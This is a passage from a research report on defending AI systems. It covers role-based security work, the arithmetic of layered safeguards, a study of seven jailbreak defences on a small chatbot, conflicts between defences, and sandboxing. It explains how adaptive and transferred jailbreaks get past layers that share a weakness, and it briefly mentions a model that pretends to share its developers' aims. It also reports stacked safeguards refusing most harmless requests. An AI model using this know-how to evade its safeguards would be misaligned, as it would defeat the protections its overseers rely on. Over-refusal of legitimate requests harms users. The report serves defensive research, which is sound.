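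The documents are more consistent on recording and checking data than on what counts as adequate protection from a jailbreak. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is narrower but more exact, because a model fails if a known or easily found jailbreak works reliably in the fields the standard covers. None of the duties in the table's last column requires a company to warn its competitors about an attack that may also work on their models, and the planned US clearinghouse deals with software vulnerabilities. Model signing, which fits the advice on supply chains, confirms who supplied a file but not whether the model is safe.

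### Turning the lists into assigned tasks

ETSI indicates which kinds of organisation are mainly responsible for each principle, but a company still has to decide which employees will do the work. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among eight roles. A solution architect identifies likely attacks, a data engineer checks incoming data and a data scientist trains the model to resist attacks. A specialist security engineer runs tests, watches the deployed system and leads the response to incidents. Both the data scientist and the security engineer must approve each new version of the model.

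The researchers applied the scheme to a pedestrian detector for self-driving cars. They combined four technical defences: mixing patches from different training images, stopping training early, adversarial training and distillation. They then measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector missed, averaged over several limits on false alarms.

| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
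|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned training labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| One-step change to the image | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Repeated small changes to the image | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Both kinds of image change | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped against every attack, but they made the system miss about 15 more pedestrians in every 1,000 when there was no attack. Processing each image took 47 milliseconds instead of 39, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 11 centimetres in those extra 8 milliseconds. Security monitoring also used 2.3 gigabytes more memory and 12% to 15% more processor time.

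The loss of accuracy may be larger than the table shows. In a separate comparison of training runs, adversarial training of the same strength raised the miss rate from 11.3% to 16.35%, and doubling the strength raised it to 23.65%. Without defences, training took 290 passes through the data, compared with 320 at the lower strength and 450 at the higher one.

Before release, the scheme requires a model to keep at least 80% of its normal performance under specified attacks. Few of the official documents set such a definite test. If performance means the share of pedestrians detected, the undefended system would need to detect about 72% under attack. It detected 64% under the one-step attack, so it would fail, while the defended system detected 85% and would pass.

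However, Zhang and colleagues report no attacks built on a different model, so their results don't show how well the system would resist transferred attacks. Adding some to the test would be useful, because Tramèr's team found a model that looked stronger against direct attacks than against those transferred from other models.

The experiment also tested the technical defences but not the division of labour, and nobody compared a company that used the eight roles with one that didn't. Early stopping and adversarial training sometimes matched or beat the full combination of defences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may have to merge roles, which weakens people's checks on one another's work.

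Some of the tasks would also be hard to scale up. The scheme calls for a set of verified clean examples equal to at least 10% of the training data. That would mean checking about 300 of the pedestrian system's 2,975 training images, but more than 15 million documents for the largest training set in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study.

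## How much protection do several layers give together?

Developers usually combine several safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth. A hosted chatbot may have filtered training data, safety training, a classifier and account monitoring, so an attack has to get past all of them. How much this helps depends on how often the layers fail on the same attack, which nobody can tell from the number of layers or from how well each one works alone.

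### If the layers fail independently

The usual case for layering is arithmetic, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If the layers fail independently and each misses a share *m* of attacks, the share that gets past all *n* of them is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, and the single safeguard is the better choice.

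Most real layers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact result for two layers that face the same attacks:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. A second layer helps whenever it catches something that the first one misses, but correlation can take away most of the benefit.

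### One weakness in every layer

An example with invented numbers shows how badly multiplication can mislead. Suppose a system has three layers. Of all attacks, 95% are ordinary, and each layer misses 5% of those. The other 5% exploit a weakness that all three layers share, and they get through every time. Each layer's overall miss rate is then

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.75%.

A developer who measured the layers separately and assumed independence would expect 0.0975³, or about 0.09% of attacks, to get past all three. The true figure is

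0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05 × 1 = 5.01%,

about 54 times as many. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly change this. A much cruder fourth layer that missed half of all attacks, whatever their type, would cut it to 2.5%.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several protections at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that the number of safety barriers does not show how much protection they give together. In its example, operators might detect a cooling failure through flow, pressure or temperature, and a separate safety system can then cut the power. Using different measurements makes it less likely that one fault will disable every check, but three different sensors would still fail together if they shared a power supply and it failed.

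Transfer is a common-cause failure too. An attack that works on two models exploits something they share, and both models may be part of one product. If a developer fine-tunes a filter from the same base model as the chatbot it guards, or trains both on the same data, text that misleads the chatbot may also mislead the filter. The filter has a different job, so this is not certain. But if the base model has open weights, an attacker can look for such text in private.

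Unlike equipment faults, attacks are also chosen deliberately. In the example, only 5% of attacks exploited the shared weakness. If someone published the weakness and half of all attacks began to exploit it, about 50% of attacks would get through, even though the layers had not changed.

### Do separately built models fail together?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from programming. Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, and programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

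A developer who uses one language model to check another also assumes that their failures are independent, although jailbreaks differ from programming mistakes. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) questions this assumption for robots, whose guardrails may use the same kind of model as the system they monitor.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven ways of training models to behave safely might fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions, such as when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model all fit easily into present training, and these three methods shared five of the seven conditions. The methods that differed most from them would generally cost developers more. Dung and Mai based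 these judgements on reasoning, not experiments, and call their analysis exploratory.

### Seven safeguards on one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how well seven real safeguards work together on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot from 2023. They ran adaptive attacks with 100 harmful requests three times. They also sent 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
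|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Check for unusual tokens | 74% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 75% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 26% |
| Standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model, a separate classifier | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
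| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six layers lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 26% to 83%. Without the guard model, the six layers together did only about 7 percentage points better than the best of them alone.

The researchers also estimated the six-layer result by attacking each layer separately and counting the requests that got past all six. This gave 47%, compared with the 57% they measured. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. When they attacked the chatbot repeatedly with no safeguard, each run succeeded 74% of the time, and the outcomes of any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. By the formula for two layers, a request would then succeed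 in both of two unprotected runs only about 67% of the time. The 47% estimate is stricter still because it counts only requests that succeeded in six separate runs.

The refusals are clearer evidence that the layers interact. Used one at a time, the layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them, but the full stack refused another 23 that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers change how the chatbot generates its answer, and together they made it refuse requests that it would have answered with either one alone.

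Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the layers tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because some harmful requests were easy to get answered and others were hard, whatever the safeguard. Controlling for this difference removed 71% of the correlation between layers other than the guard model. It removed only 34% when the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2, a chatbot that refuses more readily. They had expected the layers to fail together because all the layers surround the same model, but no two layers were clearly more alike in their failures than two runs of the attack with no safeguard.

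The results also depend heavily on the attack. The filter for improbable text stopped none of the adaptive attacks, but it blocked every prompt that contained a ready-made nonsense suffix. A layer that looks useless against an expert may therefore still stop many transferred attacks when people copy them from elsewhere and use them unchanged. The guard model showed the opposite pattern. A second kind of attack, which used about a thirtieth as many tries, got past it 19% of the time, compared with 22% when the chatbot had no safeguard.

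The study tested only single requests on small, old models, so its percentages are weak evidence about a current commercial system. But published research has shown that attackers can defeat layered pipelines, not just single safeguards.

### Detectors that notice different things

Anthropic's classifier research is more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe complemented an external classifier better than a second external classifier did, apparently because the probe ranked suspicious exchanges differently. The probe seems to help because it reads the protected model's activations, while the external classifiers read the text. Its training data do not explain the benefit, because it learned from a quarter of the same collection of exchanges, labelled by another of Anthropic's classifiers.

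This is a little surprising, since a probe depends on the model it guards and might share its blind spots. But nobody had designed the attacks in this test to beat the probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the probe on the middle layer caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the adaptive attacks. Agreement in ranking is also an indirect measure, because two detectors can rank most exchanges differently and still miss the same few dangerous ones.

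### When one defence undoes another

The layers discussed so far have at worst added no protection, but some defences weaken others. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a way to predict this for defences applied at different stages. They predict a conflict if the first defence relies on a weakness in the model that the second removes.

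For example, an ownership watermark, like a fingerprint, can be a harmless backdoor that the owner plants by adding special examples to the training data. A defence that removes backdoors may therefore remove the watermark too.

This kind of reasoning can miss conflicts between defenses. Duddu and colleagues predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would work well together, but their experiment showed that they did not.

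Sharma and colleagues built Landseer, a system published in May 2026, to find such conflicts by experiment. It automatically runs combinations of defences and compares each result with that of the same combination minus one defence. The researchers counted a change of less than 2% as negligible and more than 5% as severe. They tested more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier, with defences that act on the training data, during training, on the finished model, or when the model is in use.

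| Defences combined | Stages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark and adversarial training | Before and during training | Conflict |
| Watermark and backdoor removal | Before and after training | Conflict |
| Adversarial training and backdoor removal | During and after training | Conflict |
| Watermark and removal of outliers from the data | Both before training | No noticeable loss to either |
| Removal of outliers and adversarial training | Before and during training | Large gains for both |
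| Two defences against adversarial examples | During and after training | Large gain in robustness |

Sharma and colleagues compared their results for 15 pairs of defences with earlier research. In eight of those pairs, the two defences conflicted with each other. Three of the results contradicted at least one earlier study, perhaps because the studies used different versions of a defence or measured success differently.

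How well two defences worked together could depend on the stage at which each was applied. Adversarial training conflicted with a defence that removed backdoors from the finished model, but worked very well with one that cleaned the data beforehand. The order of defences within a stage could also matter. Cleaning the data before adding a watermark generally gave better results than the reverse, but only when the pipeline also included certain later defences. If cleaning comes second, it may treat the watermark's special examples as contamination.

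The results for pairs also did not predict the results for larger combinations. The two defences against adversarial examples strengthened each other as a pair. But when the researchers combined both with a watermark, data cleaning and backdoor removal, adding the later of those two defences made the classifier less robust.

Sharma and colleagues found that defences applied before or during training changed the performance of other defences, for better or worse, in more than 95% of combinations. They suggest that defences applied after training may be easier to combine. They used one dataset, one network design and mostly the original settings of each defence, so different settings might remove some of the conflicts. They did not test language models. The results are therefore more useful as a reason to test combinations than as a guide to choosing them.

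### Choosing layers that differ

The example with invented numbers suggests that a mediocre layer can add more protection than a good one if its weaknesses differ from those of the existing layers and the good one's don't. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research, and would often fund methods that fail in different ways before methods that fail less.

A developer can vary the input to each layer. One layer might check the prompt, another the model's internal activity, another the answer alongside the prompt, and another an account's requests over several weeks. The developer can also build the filter from a different base model and different data. A filter bought from another company may be based on the same open-weight model as the developer's own system, so the buyer should ask for a list of its components. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure could provide a first check,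 although they designed it to predict transfer between chatbots.

Some layers don't depend on any model's judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes sandboxing, which restricts what an AI agent can do, for example by preventing it from posting to the internet or changing a computer's files. A jailbreak that works on both the agent and its classifier still can't give the agent a permission it lacks. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data has a similar advantage. Neither suits every product, because some agents have to act on the internet to be useful, and some users need the removed knowledge.

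Human approval is another option for important decisions, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it is impractical in a chat service with millions of users and that people tend to trust AI systems too much. A reviewer who usually accepts the classifier's output adds little independent protection.

### Testing the whole as well as the parts

To measure how often layers fail together, a developer needs more than each layer's separate success rate. The developer has to send the same attacks through every layer and record each layer's decision, even if an earlier layer has already blocked the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also recommend running every attack on the unprotected model. When they did this, they found that four of their seven layers returned the chatbot's own answer to nearly every attack. Those layers were doing almost nothing, but without the comparison they would have seemed to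 fail together because of a shared weakness.

The choice of test attacks matters as much as their number. In the example with three layers, 100 attacks drawn at random would almost certainly reveal the problem, because on average five would get through. But if the developer's collection contained only ordinary attacks, each layer would miss 5% and all three together would miss about 0.01%, so the system would look 400 times safer than it is. A collection that includes jailbreaks from several other models, especially well-defended ones, is more likely to contain an attack that exploits a shared weakness.

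After testing the layers on a fixed collection of attacks, the developer should have skilled people attack the assembled system, since they can look for combinations that no list contains. The developer should also test the system with harmless requests, and repeat all these tests after replacing or reordering a layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard the same seven safeguards in a different order as a different system, and Landseer's results support this.

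### What each extra layer costs

If any layer can block a request, each layer can add wrongful refusals. Suppose three layers each block 1% of harmless requests. Together they block about 3% if they each block different ones, and 1% if they all block the same ones. Layers that block different requests therefore catch more attacks but also tend to refuse more harmless requests.

A developer can ease this trade-off by requiring at least two of the three layers to agree before the system refuses. If the layers made mistakes independently, wrongful refusals would fall to about 0.03%. But if each layer missed 5% of attacks, the share that got through would rise from 0.01% to about 0.7%. Anthropic's system instead averages the scores of its probe and classifier, so a high score from one can outweigh a slightly low score from the other.

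Extra layers don't necessarily multiply the computing required. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a probe combined with a classifier that ran only when necessary stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, using about a hundredth of the computing. A robot has less room for such savings because it may have to wait for a large model to assess a complicated situation before moving.

Upkeep is harder to quantify. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the filters that used only prompts blocked the same share of attacks on both chatbots, but the probes had to be retrained for the second chatbot and then behaved differently. Even on one model, a probe set to block about 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the main test. Each new model or change in users may therefore require adjusting several safeguards at once.

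Published defences can also be difficult to install. Sharma and colleagues examined 35 and integrated 11 into their system. Eleven others had no public code, and six more had bugs the researchers could not fix.

### The case for and against layering

The best-defended models use several safeguards, and FAR.AI's tests suggest that they are much more expensive to break than competing models. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of layering. A comparison within Gemini is more informative. Gemini withstood random search only in biology, which was also the field in which Google's service blocked the most requests before Gemini answered.

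Layers can also make one another more effective. An attacker may lose accuracy in getting past a classifier, and the failed attempts may alert whoever monitors the account. An attack that must evade several different detectors at once may be much harder to find than separate attacks on each. On Llama 2, none of 300 attempts got past all seven of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, but that system also refused every harmless request in their tests.

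Critics who accept all this can still object that layering creates too much confidence. A developer might show customers and regulators six safeguards that each did well in its own test, but those tests would not reveal a weakness that all six share. Bengio and colleagues credit developers with real progress on layered systems, but report that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Their figures cover models released up to August 2025.

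Systems from different companies can also share weaknesses. If several firms protect their chatbots with the same public guard model, a technique that gets past it could work on all of them, even if the chatbots have little else in common. Until that happened, each firm might test its own system and find it well protected. Dung and Mai argue that developers should be more cautious about building and releasing potentially catastrophic systems when the safeguards are likely to fail together.
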